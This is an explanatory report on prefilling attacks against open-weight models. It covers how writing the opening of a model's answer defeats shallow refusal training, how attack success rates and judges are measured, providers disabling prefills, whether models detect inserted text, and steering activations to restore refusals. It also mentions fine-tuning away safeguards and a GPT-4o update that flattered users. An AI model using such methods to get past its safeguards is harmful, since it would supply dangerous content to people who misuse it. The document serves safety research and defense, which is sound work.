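# Prefilling attacks on open-weight models and the limits of weight-level safeguards

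## Open weights, refusal training and prefilling

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the parameters that determine how it generates text, are available for anyone to download, so that they can run the model on their own hardware. Meta, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek all publish such models, normally after training them to refuse harmful requests. The person running the model can often get past this training by prefilling, which means writing the opening words of the model's answer and having the model continue from there.

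### From next-token prediction to refusals

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents two open-weight models, gives a vocabulary of 201,088. For any sequence of tokens, the model computes how probable each token in the vocabulary is as the next one. Software around the model then picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 runs. At a low setting of a parameter called temperature, the software nearly always picks the most likely token, and raising the temperature makes it more likely to pick an improbable one.

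With $x$ for the request and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ for the tokens of the answer, the model $M$ supplies at step $t$ the distribution

$$P_M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for all the answer tokens before step $t$. The next token therefore depends on the answer so far as well as on the request.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text (trillions of tokens for gpt-oss). The result is a base model, which continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Given a question about travel to Norway, it may answer, or it may write more questions about Norway, because many web pages list questions that way. Developers turn the base model into a chat model by training it further on conversations. A chat template, the rule that turns a conversation with roles into a single token sequence, marks where the user's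 text ends and the model's answer begins.

Refusal training is part of this second stage. Developers show the model harmful requests together with refusals, or reward it for refusing, and the training adjusts the weights until the opening words of a refusal become very probable after a harmful request. This does not by itself remove what the model learned in pretraining, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such knowledge as hard to remove once a model has it. Some developers therefore also filter harmful content from the pretraining data, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, where it focused on hazardous biosecurity knowledge.

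### Who runs the model

A hosted model stays on its provider's servers. Users send text through a website or a programming interface, and the provider's code assembles the token sequence, runs the model and returns the result. The provider can therefore screen requests and answers with separate filters, verify customers' identities, watch for patterns of misuse and close accounts. It can also withdraw a model. In April 2025, OpenAI reverted an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

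OpenAI has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded over three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that it can neither add mitigations nor revoke access after release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise calls the release of weights irreversible. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory, so hardware is not a great obstacle either. In November 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) estimated that open-weight models lagged the leading closed models by less than a year.

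A weight-level safeguard exists only in the model's trained parameters, so every copy of the model includes it. A system-level safeguard is separate from the parameters and works only while the operator keeps it running. On a home computer, the operator is the user. Developers can publish a filter alongside the weights, which is valuable to a business that wants a safe product, but Casper and colleagues note that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable it.

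| Protection | Level | What remains after a download |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Weights | Present, until someone retrains or edits the model |
| Filtering of pretraining data | Weights | Present; further training may restore what the model missed |
| Input and output filters | System | Present only if the user installs them and leaves them on |
| Customer checks, misuse monitoring | System | Nothing |
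| Ban on user-written answer openings | System | Nothing |
| Patching or withdrawing the model | System | Nothing for copies already in circulation |

### What prefilling is

In ordinary use the software draws the first token of the answer from the model's distribution, then the second, and so on. In prefilling, someone supplies the first $k$ tokens, written $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, and the model's own contribution starts at the token after them:

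$$y_{k+1} \sim P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k}).$$

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) give this definition in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. The supplied text is called the prefill.

Suppose a user asks a chat model which season is best for a first trip to Norway. The model would probably recommend summer. But if the user starts the model's answer with "Winter, because", the model continues from those words, most likely with a reason to go in winter, such as the northern lights. The user has not changed the question or the weights, or argued with the model.

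The technique has many legitimate uses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommended it in its documentation for controlling the format of an answer. A developer who wants a product description turned into JSON, a structured format that other programs can parse, can prefill an opening brace so that the model skips its usual introductory sentence and starts with the data. The same documentation suggests prefilling a character's name in brackets to keep a long role-play on track. In its example, a model playing Sherlock Holmes without the prefill starts its answer at the fiftieth turn by describing itself as an AI assistant.

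In a prefilling attack, the attacker sends a harmful request and writes an opening for the model's answer that signals agreement. Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, showed early on that this worked against open models. They also pointed out that a service is safe from the attack if users cannot write into the answer, whether its model is open or closed. Hosted providers can impose this restriction. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Opus 4.6, launched in February 2026, does not support prefilling. Developers who need valid JSON can use a separate feature that holds the output to a schema they define.

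A person who runs the weights at home makes that choice themselves, so safeguards stored in the weights have to work against someone who controls how the model runs. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and a defense can at best make that retraining onerous. Prefilling is a narrower threat. It needs no training data and leaves the weights unchanged, so a model could in principle withstand it and still lose its safeguards to retraining.

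### How researchers score an attack

Nearly all the evidence comes as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains an answer that a judge counts as harmful. The judge may be a person but is usually a program. For $n$ requests $q_i$, up to $K$ answers $y_{it}$ to each, and a judge $J$ that outputs 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right].$$

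The requests, the judge and the number of attempts can each move this figure a long way with no change in the model.

Some test requests are not harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reread the 160 requests in an earlier benchmark and found some that a model can answer without breaking any sensible reading of a provider's rules, such as a question about using adult dating apps. On that benchmark, Llama 2 7B, an early open-weight chat model, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 31% with no attack. Struppek and colleagues mainly use ClearHarm, a set of 179 clearly harmful requests.

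An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the answers are judged. The simplest method is a list of refusal phrases, where any answer containing none of them counts as a success. Other researchers use a classifier trained to recognize harmful answers, or give a general chat model written scoring instructions. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks, none of them prefilling, against three open-weight models and scored the results in all three ways. One attack translates the request into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Out of 150 cases, the phrase list counted 144 successes, the trained classifier 94, and the chat model 4. When the team read the 50 answers selected for one of the models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, with neither a refusal phrase nor an answer. For another attack,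 which wraps the request in layers of science fiction, the classifier counted fewer successes than the chat model, 0 compared with 56.

Part of this is error, which researchers can measure against human labels. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, did so on 596 labeled answers. A dedicated classifier caught 97% of the harmful ones, though about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three small chat models acting as judges caught between 6% and 65%. Larger judges with better instructions may well do better, but Gao didn't test any. Adding a single refusal sentence before otherwise unchanged harmful text reversed between 39% and 88% of the chat models' correct verdicts. This matters for prefilling because a prefilled model sometimes apologizes or adds warnings while still supplying the content. Vega and colleagues checked the classifier Llama Guard against one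 author's labels. By their figures, it missed about a third of the answers labeled harmful, and they suspected that phrases like "I'm sorry" were misleading it.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic for a single attempt per request. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, a judge with true-positive rate TPR and false-positive rate FPR will on average report

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

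In their example, two models each have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The reported rates are 46% and 60% because the mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the models. The formula also matters for strong defenses. If an attack truly succeeds on 2% of requests, a judge that catches nearly every success and wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers will report about 7%, and most of the answers it flags will be false positives.

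The rest of the disagreement is about what counts as success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used judges and notes that they define success differently. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), working with smaller models, concludes that a reported attack success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack.

A model can comply with a request and still produce nothing of use. Vega and colleagues found compliance fairly easy to obtain and good answers much harder: some of their successes were vague, and some were possibly wrong. StrongREJECT, a widely used scoring method, tries to allow for this. Its judge decides whether the answer is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), rates its specificity $s$ and convincingness $c$ from 1 to 5, and combines them:

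$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}.$$

Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as a success only if it scores above 0.5, so an answer rated 3 on both scales, which scores exactly 0.5, does not qualify. A higher score doesn't show that an answer is correct, because a fluent and specific answer can be false. Struppek and colleagues use a stricter standard. They count an answer only if one judge rates it at least 4 out of 5 for helpfulness to the harmful purpose and a second judge independently labels it harmful. Neither judge sees the prefill.

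ASR also depends on the number of attempts. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. At $p = 0.01$ that is 1% for one try, about 60% for 90 tries and 98% for 392. The figure of 392 comes from a comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticize, in which one attack could succeed with any of 392 answers per request and the other had only one answer. They also sampled Llama 2 7B 50 times per request at a high temperature, without any attack, and reached an ASR of 83% on the benchmark with the dating-app question. More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If its errors were independent, a judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers would flag at least one in a batch of 115 about 90% of the time.

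Someone who has a model's weights can retry a request as often as they like, so a best-of-many success rate is a reasonable measure of their chances. Struppek and colleagues report two such rates. The first counts an attack as successful if any of their 23 kinds of prefill, each in five variants, works on the request. The second is the success rate of the single best kind, again with five tries. They also sent every request 115 times without a prefill to separate the effect of prefilling from that of repeated attempts.

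## Why whoever runs the weights controls the opening tokens

Model weights need software to run them. On a home computer, the user controls this software, which turns a conversation into tokens, runs the model and selects each next token. The user can change any part of it, including the part that sets how an answer starts.

### One question, from message to tokens

Suppose a user asks a chat model, "What is the capital of France?" The software stores the question as a message with the role "user". The chat template then builds a single text from a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the turn of the "assistant", the usual name for the model's role. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a library that many people use to run open-weight models, this last marker signals to the model that an answer comes next.

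A program called a tokenizer then converts the text into a list of integers, one for each token. The model takes in the list and computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The software converts the scores into probabilities,

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. It picks a token, adds its integer to the list and repeats, until it picks the token that ends the turn.

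The model doesn't have to generate the first token of the answer in this procedure. The user can add "The capital of Spain is" right after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, then run the model. The most likely next word is "Madrid". The table shows who supplies each part of the sequence.

| Part of the sequence | Ordinary run | Prefilled run |
|---|---|---|
| Marker that opens the user's turn | Template | Template |
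| "What is the capital of France?" | User | User |
| Markers that close the user's turn and open the answer | Template | Template |
| First words of the answer | Model: "The capital of France is" | User: "The capital of Spain is" |
| Next word | Model: "Paris" | Model: "Madrid" |

Writing the opening tokens takes no special skill. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes an option called `continue_final_message`, which makes the model continue the last message of a conversation instead of starting a new one. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the same option lets the user write the start of that reasoning.

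### What prefilling does to the probabilities

In ordinary use, the probability of a whole answer of $n$ tokens is the product of the probabilities at each step:

$$P(y_{1:n}\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Prefilling fixes the first $k$ tokens as $\hat{y}_{1:k}$, so the first $k$ factors drop out, which leaves

$$P(y_{k+1:n}\mid x,\hat{y}_{1:k})=\frac{P(\hat{y}_{1:k},\,y_{k+1:n}\mid x)}{P(\hat{y}_{1:k}\mid x)}.$$

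This is an ordinary conditional probability. A user who ran the model normally many times and kept only the answers that started with $\hat{y}_{1:k}$ would get the same mix of answers as prefilling gives. But if the opening has five tokens and each has a probability of 1 in 100, the user would need about ten billion runs on average to see it once. With prefilling, they need only one run, however improbable developers make the opening.

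### Why the model cannot check who wrote a token

The model's input is a list of integers, with no record of where each one came from. If the model had produced the words "The capital of Spain is" itself, the software would have added the same integers to the list, and the next calculation would have been identical.

It's also hard to see how a developer could make a model reject outside text in its answer. The software adds each token the model generates to the input before the model generates the next one, so a model that rejected any text added after the assistant's marker could not get past the first token of any answer.

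Role markers do not stop whoever runs the weights from writing the opening tokens of an answer, because the markers are themselves tokens. Hugging Face stresses that all models of this type continue a sequence of tokens, whether or not they have been trained for chat. During chat training, the model sees many conversations in which a helpful answer follows the assistant's marker, and it learns to write one there. But the model contains no access control program that checks a user's credentials before letting them write text after the marker.

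In their threat model, Vega and colleagues assume that the attacker can obtain a prediction for the next token after any input. They point out that earlier work had assumed an attacker who can fill in only the user's part of a fixed template. The attack takes little computing. A small helper model wrote each opening in about one second on average, whereas, by their figures, methods that search for an effective prompt by optimization can take one to two hours per request.

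### Could a developer forbid it?

A model's download normally includes its chat template as a small text file. A developer could write the template so that it raises an error whenever the last message comes from the assistant. This would stop people who use the standard software unmodified from prefilling. Anyone else can edit the file, use a different template or type the markers themselves.

A tokenizer converts text to integers, and the words "The capital of Spain is" can become the same integers in a question, an answer or a letter. The tokenizer therefore can't distinguish the start of an answer from other text unless other software supplies that information. The user can also skip the tokenizer and write the integers directly, using the table that matches integers to text. That table has to come with the model because nobody could read the model's answers without it.

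A license can prohibit prefilling, either entirely or for harmful purposes, which gives the developer grounds for legal action. Such terms may well restrain a company that builds a public product on the model, since outsiders can see what the product does. But if someone prefills on a private computer, the developer will probably never find out.

A stricter approach is to encrypt the weights and publish them with a program that refuses prefills. The developer would digitally sign the program, and a security chip in the user's computer would release the decryption key only to a program with that signature. This could work as long as the chip kept the key secret. However, the model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense, because nobody could run it with software they chose. It would be closer to a hosted service running on the customer's hardware. Signing the program without encrypting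 the weights would achieve little, because any other program that could read the weights could perform the same standard calculations.

### Hosted services

A hosted provider can keep customers' text out of the answer because its own server builds the token sequence. The server must also treat a role marker typed inside a question as ordinary text, or a customer could close their own turn and begin the assistant's. A tokenizer that enforces this is useful on a server, where the customer can't replace it.

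Anthropic has withdrawn prefilling from more models than Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, all models from Claude 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview onward return an error if a request ends with a partly written answer. *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* confirms that those two models also do this. Earlier Claude models still accept prefills, although Anthropic did not offer them with extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers.

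Anthropic says it withdrew prefilling because newer models are capable enough, and follow instructions well enough, that most tasks it was used for no longer need it. It doesn't present the withdrawal as a safety measure. Its list of former uses includes getting around unnecessary refusals, so some customers with harmless requests were apparently prefilling for much the same reason as attackers do. Anthropic tells these customers that Claude now refuses more appropriately and that a clear request should be enough.

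The withdrawal covers only the last turn. Customers can still write earlier assistant messages and so show the model an answer it never gave. Anthropic has begun to restrict this too, for a different purpose. Claude may return an encrypted record of its reasoning, called a thinking block, which the customer sends back with the next message. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the server now checks whether the instructions, tools and messages that produced the block are unchanged, and returns an error if they are not. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, this applies to every account. On Claude Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 models, it applies only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026.

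The check is meant to stop others from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models. Customers can have the affected blocks dropped and continue the edited conversation, so the check doesn't prevent them from inventing earlier answers. A provider could design a stricter check because it runs the server and holds the encryption key, but a user running the model on a home computer would control both.

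Other hosted models still accept prefills. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found 22 that did so through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Anyone who hosts an open-weight model for others faces the same choice as Anthropic. If their server accepts a conversation that ends with an assistant message, and leaves that message open, customers can prefill without having the weights. Rejecting such requests protects the service but has no effect on people who download the same model.

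### Can a model notice that an opening is not its own?

Although tokens carry no record of their origin, a supplied opening may be one that the model would have been unlikely to write. The surprise of a token is $S_t=-\ln P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, which is large when the model gave the token a low probability. When the model samples the token from this distribution, its expected surprise equals the entropy,

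$$H_t=-\sum_v P(v\mid x,y_{<t})\ln P(v\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

which measures how uncertain the model was about the next token. Text from elsewhere often has more surprise than this, so in principle a model could pick up on the excess.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that chat models predict the next token with more certainty in their own answers than in other text. On its own answers, the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), so it was usually nearly certain of the next token. On web text without a chat template, the median was 1.74 nats, equivalent to choosing among about six equally likely tokens. Web text differs from chat answers in many other ways, so they also had five models answer the same 20 prompts and measured each model's entropy on every answer. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own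 answers. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such difference, which suggests that the effect comes from chat training.

To isolate the effect of surprise, they kept the preceding text fixed, added a single token and compared the entropy before ($H$) and after ($H'$). The relative change was roughly

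$$\frac{H'-H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta,$$

with $a$ positive and similar in every setting. A more surprising token therefore leaves the model less certain of what follows. In chat format $\beta$ was strongly negative, so the model became more certain even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. Outside chat format $\beta$ was near zero. They also altered the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, along directions that track surprise. Pushing them toward high surprise raised the entropy of the output, so the model appears to use this signal.

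A prefill of a few words can be enough to affect the rest of a model's answer. G. and Lindsey asked a chat model to think of a food and prefilled its answer with "Haggis is". The rest of the answer had higher entropy than when the same words followed a request to describe haggis, and the same thing happened in all eight subjects they tried. They then instructed Llama 3.1 70B to answer and afterwards report whether someone had prefilled the beginning. In the five subjects where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model assigned "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99.

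The model seems to judge whether its answer was prefilled by comparing it with what it was going to say. Replacing the stored results of processing "Think of a food" with those for the haggis request, while leaving the answer unchanged, reduced the probability that the model reported the prefill to below 0.01 in four of the five subjects and to 0.16 in the other.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found something similar in Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He asked a model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, forced a random word as its answer, and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The models typically called it an accident. Lindsey then added the activation pattern for the forced word to Claude Opus 4.1 while the model processed the sentence. Within a certain range of layers, the model disowned the word less often and sometimes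 made up a reason for having chosen it. Adding the pattern after the forced word had no similar effect. This is a weakness in open-weight models because whoever runs one can alter its activations in the same way to make it treat an opening it didn't write as its own.

Even without such interference, models are inconsistent at detecting inserted text. Wang and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs such as indie games and blockbuster games. They kept the questions on which a model chose consistently across seven wordings, then inserted text, presented as the model's own, that argued for the other option. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had written all the text. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned the inserted text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on its position, and never disowned text it had written. Only four of the eight models in the main comparison did better than chance.

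Noticing a prefill is also different from resisting it. When the prefill was the first 25 or so words of the answer, Opus 4.5 flagged it but went along with it in 28% of cases. In another 12%, it changed course without flagging anything. Detection and resistance were almost uncorrelated across all the models and conditions ($r = 0.08$). Resistance depended much more on whether the text went against the model's usual preference. A model with a strong enough aversion to harmful content might therefore stop following a harmful prefill without recognizing that someone else wrote it.

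Models detect more prefills with better prompting. In the most favorable setup that Wang and colleagues tried, Opus 4.5 recognized 95% of the passages inserted into its reasoning. Warning a model about possible prefills before it answers helps it detect and resist more of them but also causes more false alarms. But an attacker who runs the model writes the prompts and has no reason to include a warning. When the team replaced earlier assistant messages in ordinary conversations and asked models to continue, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 remarked on the change unprompted, and they rarely did.

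Models sometimes seem to detect prefills without recognizing inserted text. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, disowned most of its own successful runs on a set of programming tasks. Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had left in the text, and removing them changed the results. Style is another cue, and models detected fewer prefills when the inserted text imitated their own answers. A good enough imitation would leave nothing to detect.

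G. and Lindsey suggest that a model's sensitivity to prefills could be the basis for a defense. Such a defense would have to distinguish harmful prefills from harmless ones, such as the opening brace a developer supplies to get JSON, because the model wrote neither.

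## Why a forced opening defeats refusal training

Refusal training mainly changes how a model starts its answer to a harmful request. After the first few words, the model mostly continues the text in front of it, as it learned to do in pretraining. This is enough in ordinary use, because an answer that starts as a refusal nearly always ends as one. A prefill replaces that start with a compliant one, and most models have had little training in how to recover from it.

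### Where refusal training changes a model

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named this problem shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They call alignment shallow if it changes a base model's output probabilities mainly over the first few tokens, just enough to produce a basic refusal. They studied Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, which each come as a base model and as a chat model with refusal training. Given 330 harmful instructions, the Llama 2 chat model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

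To find out where training had changed the models, the team used a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards to write a harmful answer to each instruction. They gave the base model and the chat model the instruction and the first $k-1$ tokens of this answer, then compared their predictions for token $k$. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_k=\sum_v P_{\text{chat}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{chat}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{P_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}.$$

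The divergence is zero if the two models make the same prediction, and large if the chat model gives a high probability to tokens that the base model gives a low one. As an invented example, suppose we only consider whether the next token begins a refusal. If the base model gives this a probability of 10% and the chat model 99%, the divergence is about 2.2 nats. If later in the answer the base model gives it 1% and the chat model 2%, the divergence is about 0.004 nats.

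In both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over the rest of the answer. Qi and colleagues measured it on answers that the chat models would almost never write themselves. A prefill likewise makes a model continue text it would be unlikely to write. A few tokens into such an answer, the chat model predicts nearly the same text as a base model that never learned to refuse. When the researchers prefilled the Llama 2 chat model with the start of these answers, the attack success rate (ASR) was 42% with five tokens and 57% with 40, so most of the effect came from the first five.

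A base model can also refuse if someone writes the first words of a refusal for it. Without a prefill, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. The rate fell to 14.4% when its answer began with "I apologize" and to 2.1% when it began with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the Gemma base model, the same two prefills lowered the rate from 85.4% to 14.1% and 1.0%. Neither model had any refusal training, so they must have learned in pretraining that text with such an opening rarely goes on to comply with the request. Refusal training can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it only the opening.

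The first few tokens also matter when someone tries to remove a model's safeguards by further training. Fine-tuning the Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate (ASR) from 1.5% to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues added a penalty that mainly kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values, the ASR after fine-tuning was 4.6%. The penalty is useful for a company that fine-tunes models on its own servers for customers, but someone who has the weights can train without it.

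### Why training stops at the first words

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the examples that models learn from. People who write example answers for training refuse harmful requests from the first word. Complying for a sentence and then refusing would be odd, so hardly any examples show a model how to do this. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never writes a compliant opening, so training almost never penalizes what would follow one.

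There is also a mathematical reason. Fine-tuning on a refusal raises the probability $p$ of each of its tokens by reducing $-\ln p$. If $z$ is the model's score for the correct token,

$$\frac{\partial(-\ln p)}{\partial z}=-(1-p),$$

so the training signal is strong when the model finds a token surprising and weak when it already expects it. A base model doesn't expect "I cannot" at the start of an answer. But after "I cannot", it can predict much of the rest of the refusal, and there is less for training to change.

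Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) proved this in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. If a base model is nearly certain of the later tokens in its training answers, fine-tuning with suitably small steps changes its predictions at later positions very little. This holds both for training the model to imitate refusals and for a common method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They also measured how well the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B predicted 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. In both sets, the probability of the correct next token rose sharply after the first few positions.

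However, it levelled off at around 0.5, and the proof assumes a value close to 1. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements support only a weaker version of the assumption. At 0.5, the training signal is still half its maximum, so the argument explains why a model learns less from later tokens but not why it would learn nothing. What it does learn from them may not help much either, because the later tokens of a refusal mostly teach a model to finish a refusal it has already started, whereas a prefilled model needs to abandon an answer that began by complying.

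### A worked example

Suppose a model opens with a refusal 99 times in 100 when it receives a harmful request. Once it has begun to comply, it writes ten sentences, and at each one there is a 2% chance that it turns back and refuses. These numbers are invented. The model completes a harmful answer in

$$0.01\times 0.98^{10}\approx 0.8\%$$

of ordinary runs. A prefill removes the factor of 0.01, so the model completes the answer in $0.98^{10}\approx 82\%$ of prefilled runs.

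A developer could improve this model by making it more likely to open with a refusal or more likely to turn back later:

| Invented model | Harmful answers, ordinary runs | Harmful answers, prefilled runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8% | 82% |
| Opens with a refusal 999 times in 1,000 | 0.08% | 82% |
| Turns back with probability 20% at each sentence | 0.1% | 11% |

The two improved models look almost equally safe in ordinary tests, but only one resists prefilling. A developer who never tests with prefills could easily choose the vulnerable one. A real model's chance of switching to a refusal would vary from sentence to sentence, and would probably fall as the compliant text grew longer.

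### Does the model still recognize the request as harmful?

A compliant opening could also work by making a harmful request seem harmless to the model. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, July 2026) looked for why prefilling works in the internal activations of four small chat models: Qwen2.5 1.5B and 3B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Phi-3-mini 3.8B. With a short, affirmative prefill, Qwen2.5 1.5B refused 3% of harmful requests, down from 100% without it. The other three models refused between 0% and 5%.

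For each model, Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates whether a request is harmful. Its input was the list of numbers that the model computes at a given layer for the last token of the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, the probe gave an average harm score of 0.975 to requests that Qwen2.5 1.5B answered after a prefill, 0.966 to requests it refused without a prefill, and 0.055 to harmless requests.

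The prefill could not have changed these scores, because it comes after the request and models of this type compute each token's representation only from that token and the ones before it. Kwon points out that the informative result is the models' compliance with requests they represented as clearly harmful. The probe was also sensitive to wording, with an average score of only 0.49 on unsafe requests from a different dataset.

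Kwon counted refusals by searching answers for a list of phrases, which can overstate compliance. A closer check of 50 prefilled answers from Qwen2.5 1.5B found 48 without a refusal, 45 of which contained harmful content. So most of the recorded compliance was real, at least in that model.

The harm signal seems to somewhat influence whether a model refuses. With a weaker prefill, Qwen2.5 1.5B refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and complied with the other 29. The refused requests tended to have higher harm scores, with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72 depending on the layer. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen refused request scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is chance. With the stronger prefill, the model complied with nearly every request, however harmful it appeared.

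### Restoring the signal in different parts of the answer

Kwon then tested whether adding the harm signal to the activations for the answer would make the model refuse again. Using Qwen2.5 1.5B and 100 harmful requests, Kwon shifted the activations in the direction that the probe associates with harm, over different parts of a 22-token stretch made up of the prefill and the next 18 tokens.

| Where Kwon added the harm signal | Requests refused |
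|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| Onset of the answer only | 9% |
| First half | 42% |
| First and second halves | 41% |
| Second half only, at double strength | 6% |

The "first half" is therefore only the prefill and about seven more tokens, not half of a full-length answer. Including the prefill was essential, because adding the signal only to tokens the model had generated led to refusals in at most 3% of cases. When the prefill was included, the effect also depended on its wording. The model refused in 86% of cases after a very short opening, but in only 6% to 12% after a long one that committed it more firmly.

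Some of this effect comes simply from disturbing the model. In a related test, the harm signal produced refusals in 48% of cases, while random changes of the same size did so in 14% on average. Replacing the activations at the start of the answer produced refusals in every case, even when the replacements came from harmless requests, so Kwon discounted that result.

Kwon then got a stronger result by measuring the average difference between the model's activations when it refused and when it complied, and adding this difference early in the prefilled answers. The model refused 74% of 100 requests that were not used to measure the difference, while random changes of the same size had no effect. Phi-3-mini refused 69% in the same test. These models could evidently still refuse after a compliant opening, but the opening had moved them out of the state in which they refuse.

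*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that at the end of an instruction, a model's activations cluster by how harmful the request is, and at the chat-template tokens that follow, they cluster by whether the model will refuse. Removing those template tokens lowered Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on harmful instructions from 96% to 59%. Refusal thus depends partly on the tokens just before the answer, and a prefill moves the model past them.

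*J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) tracked both signals through the prefill in newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5 4B. It measured how strongly the activations pointed toward words such as "sorry" and "cannot" for refusal, and "illegal" and "dangerous" for harmfulness. Both signals weakened as the prefill went on. By its end, the refusal signal had dropped to the level typical of harmless requests, but the harmfulness signal was still detectable. This is stronger evidence that recognition survives than Kwon's probe scores are, because a prefill can affect the activations that Yang and colleagues measured.

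Restoring the refusal signal reduced the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 65% to 1%, while changes in random directions reduced it only to 50%. On Gemma 4, random changes worked almost as well as restoring the refusal signal, so that result provides little evidence about refusal in particular.

The signs of harm in a model's activations may even become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment in which the markers that normally open an assistant's turn were inserted partway through an answer. The activations at these markers distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones increasingly well as the answer went on, while the activations at the answer's ordinary words were much less informative. The model therefore has information about harm that could lead it to stop, but this information has little effect while it continues the text.

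### Flawed training or ordinary continuation?

Besides exploiting shallow alignment, which seems fixable with more thorough training, prefilling may work simply because language models base each new token on the preceding text. Struppek and colleagues partly attribute its success to this, arguing that an opening that implies compliance makes a refusal statistically less likely to come next.

Kwon tested this with base models. Language models draw on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, and Kwon blocked attention from the first generated tokens to the prefill. In the Qwen2.5 1.5B chat model, this raised refusals from 3% to 24% and reduced harmful content from 51% to 18%. When Kwon instead blocked the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, refusals were 1% and harmful content was 50%.

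The base version of the model has no refusal training for a prefill to overcome, yet blocking attention to the prefill had much the same effect on it. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. In the 7B base model, harmful content fell from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% in the control. Kwon concludes that a prefill works mostly through ordinary conditioning on previous text, rather than by switching off a safety mechanism.

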